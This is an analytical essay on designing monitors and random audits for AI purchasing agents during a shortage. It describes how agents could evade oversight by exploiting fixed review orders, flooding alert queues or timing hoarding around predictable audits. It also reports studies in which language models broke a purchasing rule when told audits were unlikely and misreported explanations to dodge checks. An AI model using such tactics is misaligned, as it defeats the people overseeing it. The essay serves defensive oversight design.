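The varying threshold tightens when damage would be high and relaxes when it would be low, which reduces the loss by about a quarter, entirely through less damage. If the varying threshold changes twice, as the published hours suggest, it produces about ten false alarms a day, as the fixed one does, but mostly moves them to the hours when tighter scrutiny prevents the most damage. Once each change adds about 45 to the loss, the best varying threshold is the fixed one, because even a single change then adds more to the loss than it removes.

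The relaxed hours are also less risky than a 23-hour delay suggests. An attack that starts in hour 10 is caught by hour 12, because the detector has already accumulated evidence when the threshold drops. A monitor that tightens when the port closes could likewise catch agents that were already hoarding, if the hoarding hasn't become part of its baseline by then.

### When false alarms rise together with the damage

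A busy hour makes an attack on the water network more harmful, but in the model it doesn't make normal readings noisier, so the tradeoff between detection delay and false alarms stays the same all day. A port closure raises both the damage from hoarding and the number of false alarms, so the case for tightening scrutiny is weaker there.

Suppose a shock multiplies the damage by *a* and multiplies false alarms by *b* at every threshold. The loss becomes

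*b* × *C* × *FP* × *T* + *a* × damage.

Dividing the whole expression by *a* doesn't change which threshold is best, so the monitor should act as if damage were unchanged and a false alarm cost *C* × *b*/*a*. It should tighten if damage grows by the larger factor and relax if the cost of a false alarm does.

In a made-up ten-day example, a hoarder does damage of 15 a day until the monitor detects it. A setting that detects the hoarder within one day produces false alarms that cause a loss of 160 over the ten days, and each extra day of delay halves that loss. The table shows the total loss, with the lowest figure in each column in bold.

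| Days until the monitor notices | Ordinary conditions | Damage triples | Damage and false alarms both triple | Damage triples, false alarms rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | **170** | 330 | 890 |
| 3 | 85 | 175 | 255 | 535 |
| 4 | **80** | 200 | **240** | 380 |
| 5 | 85 | 235 | 255 | 325 |
| 6 | 95 | 275 | 285 | **320** |

If a shock triples the harm from each day of hoarding but leaves the number of false alarms unchanged, the monitor should aim to notice a hoarder in two days instead of four. If false alarms also triple, the target should stay at four days. If they rise tenfold instead, the target should relax to six days.

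In the constructed example, doubling the spread of scores raises false alarms about fifty-fold at a threshold of 3, but few shortages make hoarding fifty times as harmful. The ratio is only a rough guide because a shock doesn't multiply false alarms equally at every threshold. In the water network with the fixed threshold, the detector already raises a false alarm in about 43% of hours, so the rate couldn't triple.

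Reducing *b* restores some of the case for tightening. If a monitor compares each store with equally exposed stores and this removes most of the extra noise, false alarms barely rise and the higher damage justifies tightening. It therefore makes sense to fix the baseline before lowering the threshold.

The water model also takes the day's demand as known, so the defender can plan a timetable, but nobody knows in advance when a port will close. A monitor can instead tie its rule to the event, for example by deciding now which threshold will apply to oil orders in a region once the port authority confirms a closure there. If the monitor chooses that threshold on the assumption that agents will learn the rule, it loses nothing when they do.

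The water model also has no limit on how many alarms the defender can investigate, and its attacker never stops early. A hoarder could stop after one day, before a detector with a two-day delay raises an alarm. The case study is a calculation from one demand curve and includes no real attacks.

### A fixed review order tells agents what nobody will read

When there are more alerts than reviewers can read, an agent also benefits from knowing which ones they read first. Suppose that during the shortage the monitor raises 50 alerts a day of each of three types: oversized orders, orders from unapproved suppliers, and late stock reports. Reviewers can read only 50 alerts a day in total. An agent that defects gains £400 if its method sets off an oversized-order alert, £200 for an unapproved-supplier alert and £100 for a late-report alert. Getting caught costs it £1,000.

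If reviewers always start with oversized orders, they read all of them and nothing else. An agent can then hoard through an unapproved supplier at no risk, and the review records will show that every oversized order was properly reviewed.

To deter a type of defection, the chance of a review must be higher than the gain divided by the loss, which is 40%, 20% and 10% for the three types. Because these add up to less than 100%, the monitor can choose one type at random each morning for the reviewers to read, with probabilities of 57%, 29% and 14%, and an agent will lose on average from any type of defection. Reading 29, 14 and 7 alerts of the three types every day gives nearly the same probabilities, as long as reviewers choose at random within each type. Both methods deter all three types with the same 50 reviews that previously deterred one.

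If the shock doubles the number of alerts of each type to 100, 50 reviews cover only half the alerts of the type the monitor draws. The chance of a review falls to 29%, 14% and 7%, and all three forms of defection become worthwhile for agents again. The monitor would need more than 70 reviews a day to deter all three, and with fewer it has to decide which form to leave undeterred.

Random review order can do worse than a fixed order when agents don't adapt. If the only defectors were placing oversized orders and never changed their method, reviewers who always started with oversized orders would catch them every day, while random review would catch them on 57% of days. Randomizing protects against agents that adapt, so a monitor with good reason to think its agents don't adapt can randomize less.

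Fixed rankings can separate true alerts from false ones in recorded data. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) tested five ways of ranking security alerts on eight datasets. Three of them put true alerts above false ones: ranking by severity, by how many alerts had accumulated in one place and time, and by how varied those alerts were. Ranking by how rare an alert type was did not do significantly better than chance, which gives little support for reviewing the strangest cases first. A weighted combination of all five did best. But the attacks were already recorded, so the attackers couldn't respond to the ranking. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) notes that a 2019 method for choosing alerts when analysts have limited time has the same weakness, because it treats the threat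 as static.

### Computing the odds for real queues

The odds are easy to work out with three types and round numbers, but harder in a real queue, where the types differ in how many alerts they produce, how long each alert takes to review and which agents can trigger them.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Get Your Workload in Order*, using the case of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where staff open patient records about 1.8 million times on a workday and set off more than 30,000 alerts. Some alerts point to snooping, such as an employee opening a neighbour's file, but most come from innocent activity.

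Their auditor chooses two things:

- a cap for each alert type, which limits how much of the reviewers' time that type can take up
- a set of possible orders in which to read the types, with a probability for each order.

Potential snoopers can see this policy but not the order drawn on a given day. Each either picks the record with the best balance of gain and risk or leaves the records alone. The auditor tries to minimize their total expected gain.

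For given caps, a linear program, a standard way of optimising under constraints, finds the best probability for each review order. Even seven alert types can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so the method starts with a single order and solves that small problem. It then builds another order, one alert type at a time, that would further reduce the snoopers' gain, adds it to the set and solves again, until it can't find an order that helps. To find the caps, it starts with high values and lowers them step by step as long as the result improves.

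In a small test with four alert types and capacity for two reviews, the best policy capped each type at one review and chose at random among four review orders. The type that offered an attacker the least got a review 38% of the time and the type that offered the most got one 64% of the time, so an attacker risked review with any type. On tests of this size, the step-by-step search for caps came within about 1% of the optimum after checking roughly 2.5% of the possible caps.

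One dataset covered 28 workdays at a hospital, where seven alert types produced about 420 alerts a day in total. The method deterred every potential snooper there once reviewers could handle about 90 alerts a day. Reviewing the alert types in a fixed order, starting with the most valuable to a snooper, did very badly on the same data. On a second dataset, of 1,000 credit applications, the method again reduced the loss to zero at the higher budgets, and the fixed order again did badly.

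To get the figure of 90, Yan and colleagues made up the gains and penalties and assumed that every employee in the sample was a potential snooper who calculated perfectly. Their comparison between a random and a fixed order is probably more reliable than the number of reviews needed for full deterrence, though they say they don't know how sensitive the comparison is to their assumptions.

Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, let both the attacker and the defender adapt as the alert queue changes. The attacker sees which alerts are waiting and which ones reviewers have already read. It also knows the odds that the defender uses, which depend on how many alerts of each type are waiting.

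Such policies are too complicated to list, so a double oracle procedure builds them up gradually. Each side starts with a few simple policies, and a linear program finds each side's best mixture of them. A neural network then learns by trial and error to perform as well as it can against the defender's mixture, and a second network does the same against the attacker's. The procedure adds both new policies to the set and repeats until neither side can improve much, which took fewer than 15 rounds in these experiments.

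They tested this in two settings:

| | Computer intrusions | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Source of alerts | Suricata, a widely available intrusion detector, run on recorded network traffic | A classifier trained on half of a set of 284,807 card transactions and run on the other half |
| Average false alerts per half hour | About 92,000 | 96 |
| Reviews per half hour | 1,000 in the main comparison | 20 in the main comparison |
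| Result | About 50% better than spreading reviews evenly over the types | Typically at least 25% better than an even spread and two earlier game-theoretic methods |

In the intrusion case, spreading reviews evenly across alert types worked much better than following Suricata's built-in priorities. A monitor that lacks the time or skill to compute the best odds of reviewing each type could so get part of the benefit by giving every type a share of the reviews. Misjudging how many attacks the attacker could mount made the result about 5% worse for intrusions and less than 10% worse for fraud.

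In the fraud case, one of the earlier methods did better than this one against a simpler attacker that always chose the most valuable targets, by 8% with few reviews and 13% with many. Preparing for a clever attacker can make a method less effective against a simple one.

The intrusion result may also be too optimistic for purchasing agents, because a hoarding agent might set off only one alert. An attack in that test set off between 6 and more than 2,000 alerts, and the defender needed to read only one of them to catch it.

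Both methods would work less well during a shock, because they estimate the usual number of false alerts from past logs. In the three-type example, odds that deterred every form of defection with 50 alerts per type deterred none with 100. Tong and colleagues' policy can detect that the queue has grown, but it was trained on ordinary conditions. A supermarket chain could include simulated port closures in the training. It would have to guess how many false alerts a closure causes, but guessing in advance is better than reusing last month's average.

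### Whether AI agents respond to the chance of a review

These results come from theory and simulation and predate today's AI agents. The attackers are equations or small neural networks designed only to exploit the review policy. A purchasing agent may not respond to its chance of being reviewed, or may respond differently.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested something close to this with twelve language models acting as a company's purchasing chatbot. A new regulation required purchases over $1,000 to go to suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

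When the prompt only stated the requirement, ten of the twelve models always complied. Compliance fell for seven models when the prompt added that enforcement was by random audit, that being flagged was "unlikely but possible", and that the fine was $2,400. It fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, from 83% to 62% for GLM 4.7 Flash, and by between 4 and 12 percentage points for the other four. The remaining five models still complied every time.

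Some models seem to weigh the gain from breaking a rule against the penalty only when someone gives them figures. The three models that changed most looked like followers in a Stackelberg game when the prompt mentioned a small chance of a $2,400 fine, which on average costs much less than the certain $2,400 saving from breaking the rule. They mostly kept to the rule when the prompt mentioned no penalty, although a pure calculator would have broken it then too. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result with a well-known study of daycare centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price.

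On this evidence, a monitor that tells agents reviews will be rare during the shortage could make some of them less compliant than if it said nothing. It seems safer to tell agents that the rule still applies and to keep the odds of a review in the monitor's own written plan, even though in theory agents should know the odds because that is what deters them.

Agents or their owners may still estimate the chance of review from experience. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that learns about an inspector from periods without an audit. After enough of them, the firm expects few audits even from an inspector who is trying as hard as possible. An owner who keeps records can learn this way even if the agent can't because it keeps no memory between tasks.

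There is also evidence that language models exploit an audit rule when someone explains the payoffs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked models to report how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. A checker with a limited budget can test such a report by changing one part of the question and seeing whether the answer changes. If the checker follows the intuitive rule of testing the parts that the model calls important, the model can avoid all tests by calling every part unimportant. Avoiding tests benefits the model because they are noisy, so even an honest report loses points when tested.

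When the payoffs were explicit, the five commercial models in the study switched almost completely between honest and suppressed reports as the audit rule changed. The test was a single choice with the incentives laid out, so it is better evidence that models can follow such incentives than that they will look for them during ordinary work. A review queue can easily create the same incentive. If reviewers start with the orders that agents mark as exceptional, agents do better by marking fewer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose making some of the checks independent of what the model reports.

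Recent theory also omits features of real queues. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal audit policies against strategic agents but leaves noisy or partial checks for future work, and an overloaded reviewer's checks are often both noisy and partial. None of these studies tests whether AI agents that know a queue's reading order move to the types that nobody reads. Researchers could test this in Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing simulation by using a fixed order for half of the agents and a random one for the rest.

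### Flooding the queue

An agent that can't avoid an alert may still be able to hide it by triggering many others. Yan and colleagues assume that attackers almost never do this, because the effort would outweigh the benefit of a few undetected violations. That is plausible for hospital staff, who would have to open many files, but a purchasing agent can produce harmless orders that look odd with almost no effort.

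Security staff have known about alert flooding for decades. An attacker sends traffic that imitates intrusions, and the analyst can no longer find the real one. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) describes the FBI's March 2001 warning about Stick, an unreleased program that automated the tactic. During a port closure, honest agents trigger many of these false alerts, so a defector needs to add few or none.

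Separate review quotas for each alert type limit the damage from a flood of pointless alerts. With the daily quota of 29 reviews for oversized orders, each of the usual 50 alerts has a 58% chance of being reviewed. If someone adds 200 pointless alerts of the same type, the chance drops to about 12%, and hoarding through oversized orders becomes worthwhile again. The chances for alerts about unapproved suppliers and late stock reports don't change, but without quotas, those alerts could lose reviews too.

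The monitor can also limit how much of a quota any one source takes up by combining all of a store's alerts into one case. A store that floods the queue then gets one case with unusually many alerts. The flood may make its source easier to find, since *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* found that an accumulation of alerts helps to identify real attacks. But the stores nearest the port will accumulate alerts even if their agents behave honestly, so the monitor should compare each store's total with those of equally exposed stores. If one owner controls many agents, the monitor should combine their alerts as well.

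Older work on network security limits the rate of alerts. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) proposes a limit under which a flood of alerts takes more of the attacker's resources as it grows. The 2008 paper uses a token bucket, which allows a source a short burst of alerts and then only a low, steady rate. It combines this with a map of how attacks usually unfold, so that the limit doesn't discard the few alerts that together indicate a serious attack. A purchasing monitor could hold back the tenth alert about order size from one store but always let through the first sign that the store's reported stock doesn't match its deliveries.

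The remaining option is to let software read every alert first. In the study behind *SherAgent* (2026), a system that uses language models to investigate security alerts, analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes per serious alert. At that pace, the 681 alerts that a threshold of 3 produces in the constructed example would take analysts 114 to 227 hours a day.

Suppose an automated first reader closes 90% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 15% of the real cases. About 79 alerts would remain, 12 of them involving defectors, and reviewing 50 at random would find seven or eight of the defectors. Without the first reader, reviewing 50 alerts at random would find one, and reviewing the 50 with the highest scores would find five. The assumed error rates are not unreasonable given how Anthropic's two-stage screen performed, but that screen was used on a different task in calm conditions.

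A first reader that follows the same instructions every day is also a fixed rule that agents can learn. If they discover which explanations it accepts, and it begins to close 60% of the cases of real defection, reviewers will find about four defectors in their 50 reviews. They would have found more by reading the highest-scoring cases without a first reader. The monitor can make this harder for agents by having the first reader check their claims against delivery records and supplier notices that they can't edit. Reviewers should also read a few randomly chosen closed cases, because otherwise nobody will notice when the first reader starts accepting false excuses.

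## Timing audits so that agents cannot predict them

An agent that keeps its deviation score below the alert threshold never enters the review queue, however well the monitor ranks that queue. A random audit can still reach the agent because it selects agents regardless of score. Random audits are most useful during a shock, when the highest scores identify far fewer of the defectors but each agent's chance of being randomly audited stays the same. They also keep working when most of a peer group is hoarding, or when a moving baseline has shifted so far that a hoarder's orders look normal, as long as the auditor checks facts such as the stock in the storeroom.

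### The deterrence condition

For an agent that never triggers an alert, the chance of getting caught is the probability *a* that an audit reaches it times the chance *d* that the audit finds the fault. With *g* again for the gain from defecting and *L* for the loss if caught, audits deter the agent if

*a* × *d* × *L* > *g*.

Deterrence depends as much on the quality of audits as on their number. If reviewers do twice as many audits but rush, so that each audit is half as likely to find a fault, deterrence doesn't change. For hoarding, counting the cases in the storeroom gives a high detection probability *d*, while skimming the agent's order log probably gives a low one.

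The penalty *L* is harder to define because an AI agent owns nothing that anyone could fine, whereas a firm can lose money, a contract or its reputation. A penalty affects the agent only through whatever counts towards its target. For example, the chain could take back the hoarded oil and deduct it from the store's results, or lower the limit on orders that the agent may place without approval. Replacing the agent with another model may not be a penalty if the agent gives no weight to its own future. The agent's owner has more to lose, such as a place in the sharing arrangement or permission to run the agent unattended, so audits probably deter mainly through the people who write the agent's instructions and choose its settings. This is an inference, since research on inspection timing covers people, firms and local governments.

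Even if nobody weighs the penalties for hoarding against the gains, a chain that copies its most successful stores will spread hoarding unless the penalties are larger on average.

### What 20 audits a day can deter

Suppose the monitor audits 20 of its 10,000 agents each day, chosen uniformly at random. Each agent has a 0.2% chance of being audited on a given day. Its chance of being audited at least once during a 30-day shock is 1 − 0.998³⁰, or about 6%. If 20 agents defect throughout the shock, the audits will reach about one of them.

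During the shortage, a hoard is worth £400 and a store that gets caught loses £1,000. The table assumes that an agent hoards from the first day and that any later audit detects the hoarding.

| Audits a day | Chance of an audit within 30 days | Expected loss from hoarding |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | £58 |
| 50 | 14% | £140 |
| 100 | 26% | £260 |
| 170 | 40% | £402 |

It takes about 170 audits a day to deter hoarding, and more than 200 if an audit finds only 80% of faults. With 20 a day, the penalty would have to be about £6,900. Twenty uniform audits a day can therefore deter small breaches with large penalties, but not a profitable hoard. (Unequal odds can do better, at the price of lower odds for everyone else.)

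Even the 6% applies only if auditors can see what an agent did weeks ago. If an audit reveals only the current day's behaviour, an agent that hoards for one day faces a 0.2% chance of discovery. An agent that starts hoarding in the last week of the shock faces about a 1.4% chance, unless auditors keep checking that week after the shock ends.

### What happens when the dates are known

When audits are this unlikely, the monitor should at least keep agents from knowing when no audit will happen. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, measured what happens when agents do know. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many air-quality stations measure particle pollution only every sixth day, and publishes the dates before the year begins. Daily measurement would raise a station's annual cost from about $21,000 to $41,000. Zou used satellite readings to compare pollution on measured and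 unmeasured days around 1,193 stations in 563 counties between 2001 and 2013.

The air held 1.6% more particle pollution on unmeasured days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so few other explanations fit. Zou found no gap around stations that measured every day, or around monitors for pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 places where a station that measured every sixth day had closed, the gap had been about 2.1% before the closure and disappeared afterward.

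The gap was over 7% when counties had more at stake because their fine-particle level had exceeded the annual standard the previous month. After months far below the standard, there was no gap. When stations closed, pollution rose on the former measuring days and hardly changed on the others. Polluters therefore seem to have cut back briefly on measuring days, without polluting more on other days to compensate. Local governments may have helped coordinate this, because on measuring days they were 10% more likely to issue warnings asking residents to drive less and save energy.

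The pattern suggests that a chain could test a fixed audit calendar in quiet months, find no sign that agents exploit it, and then discover in a shortage that they do. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from counties rather than AI agents and from months of bad air rather than sudden shocks, and the satellite data can't identify who cut back. More frequent checks may help. Around stations that measured every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou reports that some of these stations still showed a response.

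Agents can roughly predict unannounced audits if the interval between them is regular. American nursing homes get unannounced inspections about once a year, and *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) found that 74% take place between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. For roughly the first 35 weeks, the chance of an inspection is close to zero. Homes provide less staff time and care in that period and more as the next inspection approaches. Patients are more likely to die when effort is low. The homes don't seem to know the exact date, since staffing jumps once inspectors arrive and not in the days before.

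Gandhi and colleagues used these patterns to model how homes would respond to other inspection schedules. The same number of inspections at fully unpredictable times would save 10% more lives, the same gain as from making 10% more visits, but regulators would have 2.7% less information about quality in an average week. Inspections at fixed, known intervals would save 12.9% fewer lives. These results are simulated, and no regulator has tried the change, but the decline in effort after an inspection comes directly from the data.

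A monitor could easily make its audits predictable by trying to be fair. Suppose it shuffles the list of 10,000 agents and works through it at 20 a day, so that every agent gets one audit in 500 days. An agent audited early in the cycle is then safe for more than a year. If the port closes during that time, the agent's chance of an audit is zero instead of 6%. The monitor should include every agent in every day's draw, including those it audited yesterday.

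### When theory favours random timing

Random timing is not always the best choice. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle (2023) model an employer who hires a worker for a project but cannot see whether the worker works or shirks. Work can produce a breakthrough, shirking can cause a breakdown, and either one ends the project. Each inspection costs the employer money, and if it reveals past shirking, the employer fires the worker. Ball and Knoepfle look for the cheapest inspection schedule that keeps the worker working throughout.

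Random inspections are best when effort mainly prevents breakdowns, as with someone guarding a nuclear plant, and inspections at regular intervals when effort mainly speeds up breakthroughs, as with an entrepreneur developing a product.

The difference comes from how a shirker regards the date of an inspection. An inspection next month is a threat only if the project lasts that long. When shirking causes breakdowns, a shirker's project will probably end early, so an early inspection matters much more to them than a late one. The risk of an early inspection then worries them more than the chance of a late one reassures them. In effect they are averse to risk about the date, so a random date deters them more than a fixed one. When effort produces breakthroughs, a shirker's project lasts longer than an honest worker's, so late inspections remain a threat. The shirker then prefers a random date,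 and a fixed one deters them more.

Let *X* be the expected cost of the next inspection to the employer, discounted for the time until it happens and for the chance that the project ends first. *X* is close to 1 for an immediate inspection and close to 0 for a distant one. In one of Ball and Knoepfle's breakdown examples, the shirker's loss is proportional to *X*². An inspection on a fixed date with *X* = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25. A coin toss between an early date with *X* = 0.9 and a late one with *X* = 0.1 costs the employer the same on average, but raises the shirker's expected loss to (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. In their breakthrough example, the loss is proportional to the square root of *X*, and the fixed date does better, with a loss of 0.71 against 0.63 for the coin toss.

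However, once the early date in the coin toss has passed, the worker knows that nobody will come until the late one. The best random schedule avoids this by keeping the chance of an inspection the same at every moment, so a week without an inspection does not help the worker predict the next one. With the numbers in the breakdown example, this schedule costs about 24% less than the cheapest regular schedule that works.

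The result changes if shirking only sometimes leaves evidence. A second inspection soon after the first is then unlikely to find anything new, so the best policy leaves a gap after each inspection. If evidence is rare enough, regular intervals are best even for preventing breakdowns. Constant odds of inspection are best again if the worker can quickly erase the evidence by behaving well just before an inspection, as when a store can sell off its hoard the day before a stock count.

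In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020), the purpose of an inspection determines its timing. In the model, a firm earns more when the public believes its product is good. Quality changes at random, but effort makes good quality more likely, and a regulator can inspect the firm and publish what it finds. There are no fines, so the only penalty for poor quality is a lost reputation.

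If a regulator inspects a firm only to keep it working hard, the cheapest policy is to inspect at random, with odds that stay constant over time. If it mainly wants to know the firm's quality, it should inspect at regular intervals, because it learns little from checking a firm it has just checked. When both purposes matter, the regulator leaves a recently inspected firm alone for a fixed period. When that period ends, it inspects some of these firms immediately and puts the rest on a list from which it picks at random with constant odds.

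A supermarket chain might use both fixed and random timing. Finding a new supplier resembles a breakthrough, so the chain could check progress on that every Monday. Honest stock reports prevent a breakdown of the sharing arrangement, so the chain should check those at random times.

Neither model includes a shock. Ball and Knoepfle hold every rate constant, and in the other model quality fluctuates under fixed rules. Applying either model to a port closure therefore requires inference, but two conclusions seem fairly safe.

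In Ball and Knoepfle's breakdown case, the inspection rate needed to keep a worker honest is proportional to (*U*₀ − *U*₁)/*U*₁, where *U*₀ is the worker's payoff from shirking forever without inspections and *U*₁ is the payoff from honest work. In their example, *U*₀ = 2 and *U*₁ = 1.25, so raising *U*₀ by 25%, to 2.5, raises the required rate by two-thirds. A moderate increase in the gain from hoarding could therefore require far more audits. However, this calculation compares two stable situations and leaves out the transition between them.

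When a monitor confirms a shock, it should cancel all audit holidays, the periods when agents that have passed an audit are exempt from another. A clean audit in May is weak evidence of how an agent will behave after its incentives change in June, and an agent still on holiday would know that it would not be audited just when hoarding became profitable.

Random audits also provide information during a shock, although according to the theory they are less efficient for that purpose. In the constructed example, the monitor should tighten its alert threshold if the defection rate exceeds about 2.2%. If the rate were 2.2% and audits found every fault, the 140 random audits completed in the first week would have a 4% chance of finding no defectors. Finding none is therefore fairly good evidence against tightening the threshold for all agents, but it is weak evidence about a small exposed group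 such as the oil buyers.

### Whether to announce heightened auditing

The monitor may want to tell owners that it is auditing more during the shortage. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that an announcement can reduce offences without extra officers. In its example, 50 of 100 citizens will commit a crime unless they are certain to get caught, and the police can check 50 people. If the police pick 50 at random, nobody is certain to get caught, so all 50 potential offenders commit a crime. Suppose instead that half of the potential offenders and half of the other citizens have brown eyes. If the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, only the 25 potential offenders without brown eyes commit a crime.

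An arbitrary crackdown targets a group that is no more likely to offend than others, such as people with brown eyes. Auditing agents more because they are riskier is a different policy. An arbitrary crackdown works only if people know about it beforehand and can't switch groups. A store under a crackdown could ask a sister store to place its order, so the chain should choose whole groups of stores that share an owner.

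With 20 audits a day, the monitor can do 600 in a 30-day shock. If it spreads them over 10,000 stores, each store has a 6% chance of an audit, which is too low to deter anyone from taking a £400 hoard. If the monitor instead picks 1,400 stores at random, tells their owners, and does all 600 audits there, each of these stores has about a 43% chance of an audit. Its expected loss from hoarding is then £430, which gives it a reason not to hoard. The other 8,600 stores know they won't be audited. They weren't deterred from taking a £400 hoard before, but they may now commit smaller breaches that an expected loss of £58 might have prevented.

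Whether concentrating audits helps depends on how offending responds to the chance of a check. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that equal treatment is best if each increase in that chance deters less than the one before. A crackdown is better if offending hardly falls until checks become frequent, and even then it needs only two groups, checked at different rates. Equal treatment seems to suit nursing homes, where effort responds most to the first increases in inspection risk, which is why Gandhi and colleagues find that spreading the risk over time helps. Nobody seems to have measured how AI agents respond to the chance of a check.

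Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares school tests with speed patrols and argues that incentives need to be concentrated where the required action is difficult. For students who find learning hard, this means announcing exactly what the test will cover. Varas and colleagues summarise his conclusion as saying that monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise. A shock makes a sharing rule harder to follow and leaves reviewers with less time, so by this reasoning it would strengthen the case for announcing audits in advance.

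Police in the Belgian province of East Flanders tell drivers which section of highway will have radar controls and in which six-hour period, but they hide the radar machine and don't reveal which direction it covers. They also keep a second machine in reserve for roads they haven't announced. Using data on 6.5 million cars and 206,146 tickets from 2000 to 2003, Eeckhout and colleagues estimate that the value of the lives saved by a little more enforcement would about equal its cost. A chain could similarly announce the region and month of its audits, keep the choice of stores secret, and save a few audits for stores outside that region.

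An announced increase in audits has to be real, because owners who keep records of audits will soon notice if it isn't. Some criminologists recommend publicized crackdowns followed by a secret return to light policing, on the theory that people will keep overestimating the risk. Eeckhout and colleagues reject this because it requires people to be systematically wrong. A real increase that is still too small may backfire by showing owners how unlikely an audit is. Any announcement should go to owners and not into the agents' prompts, given how some models reacted to the audit odds in Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing test.

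### Running the lottery

The monitor should fix the audit rate before a shock, while nobody is under pressure to lower it. Once alerts far outnumber reviews, the people doing random audits will look like spare staff. The written plan should state the normal rate, any higher rate that starts when an outside source confirms a shock, and who does the audits. Agents can predict an audit that every shock triggers, so random audits should continue alongside it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that outside evaluators who work inside AI companies combine continuous assessment with targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes.

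The simplest fair lottery draws from the full list of agents every day, so an agent's chance of being audited doesn't depend on its past audits. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) requires inspection plans to have this "memoryless" property. Its scheduling method tests whether the intervals between inspections of the same unit follow an exponential distribution, the pattern that constant odds produce, and rejects any plan that fails. A monitor that draws daily doesn't need to reject plans, but it can run the same test on its past audits. If the intervals are too regular, someone is probably overriding the lottery.

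Agents must not be able to see or influence the random draw that selects stores for audit. Purchasing agents may have access to calendars, shared folders and ticketing systems, so an entry such as "stock count, store 412, Thursday" could reveal the audit. The monitor should make the draw as late as practical, on a system that the agents can't access, and use a list of stores from records that they can't edit. Auditors should start with copies of the logs, so that the agent doesn't notice a sudden increase in reading and change its behaviour before anyone counts the stock.

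Because the audit schedule is secret, a dishonest or overworked operator could skip an awkward store and claim that the random draw never picked it. A standard method from cryptography prevents this. Each morning, the monitor generates a long random number, the seed, and gives an outside party, such as the chain's internal auditor, a hash of it, which is a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the seed. The monitor then uses a published formula to generate that day's list of stores from the seed and a public random number that appears only later, such as a national lottery result. After the audits, the monitor reveals the seed. The auditor checks it against the fingerprint, recalculates the list, and compares the list with the audits that took place.

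Using a new seed each day limits a leak to one day's audits. The log should also include the list of eligible agents, the time of the draw and a reason for every audit that didn't take place. During a shortage, staff will cancel some visits for good reasons, such as a closed road. If most of the cancelled visits were at the stores nearest the port, the real audit rate there was lower than planned, and so was the chance *a* in the deterrence condition.

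## Dividing audits between risky agents and a random sample

Drawing 20 audits a day uniformly at random gives each agent only a 6% chance of being audited during a 30-day shock, which won't stop a store from keeping a £400 hoard. Without adding audits, the monitor can raise the odds for agents that could gain more or do more harm. A *risk-weighted audit* is one drawn at random with these unequal odds.

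Because this is still a lottery, it can keep the *audit floor*, the lowest audit probability that any agent faces however safe it looks, above zero. If the monitor instead ranked all 10,000 stores by risk and audited the top 20 every day, the store in 21st place would never be audited while the ranking stayed the same. If the monitor worked down the list, audit dates would be as predictable as in any other fixed rotation.

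### What should set the weights

For deterrence, the agent's possible gain matters most, because the odds of an audit needed to deter it rise in proportion to that gain. But the harm to others can be much larger than the gain. An agent that orders for a regional warehouse could leave 40 stores without oil while gaining no more toward its own target than an agent that orders for one store. Harm that the chain can't undo deserves extra weight too. The chain can share out hoarded oil that an auditor finds in a storeroom, but it can't recover oil that the store has already sold.

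The weights should also reflect how well alerts still work for each group of agents. The port closure makes the oil buyers' scores noisy, but agents that buy only rice behave much as before. The alert threshold still catches most defectors among the rice buyers, so auditing them adds less.

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) calculates how much more to audit where an automated score is unreliable. If the gap between the score and the audited result has about five times the variance in one group of cases, the audit probability there should be higher by about the square root of five, or a little more than twice as high. In the constructed example, the variance of honest scores quadruples, so the affected agents should get about twice the usual audit probability. But the rule is designed to estimate average quality accurately, not to deter misconduct, so it offers little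 guidance on how large the weights should be when hoarding suddenly becomes advantageous.

In the same study, a policy that had to learn the noise from completed audits adjusted audit rates in the right direction, but too cautiously at first. Even so, dividing agents into rough groups worked better than giving every agent the same chance of an audit. On the first day of a shock, a monitor can probably manage only two or three groups.

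### Fifteen audits for the oil buyers and five for everyone else

Suppose the monitor gives 15 of its 20 daily audits to the 500 oil buyers and five to the other 9,500 stores, and picks stores at random within each group. A hoarding store still loses £1,000 if auditors catch it.

| | Uniform draw | Weighted: oil buyers | Weighted: other stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits a day | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Chance of an audit on a given day | 0.2% | 3% | 0.05% |
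| Chance within 30 days | 6% | 60% | 1.6% |
| Expected loss from hoarding | £58 | £600 | £16 |

The oil buyers now face an expected loss of £600 for a £400 hoard, so hoarding doesn't pay. Audits would still deter them if each one found only 57% of hoards, and nine audits a day would be enough if audits were perfect. But if a store starts hoarding on day 15 or later, the odds of catching it fall below the necessary 40% unless auditors also check that period afterwards.

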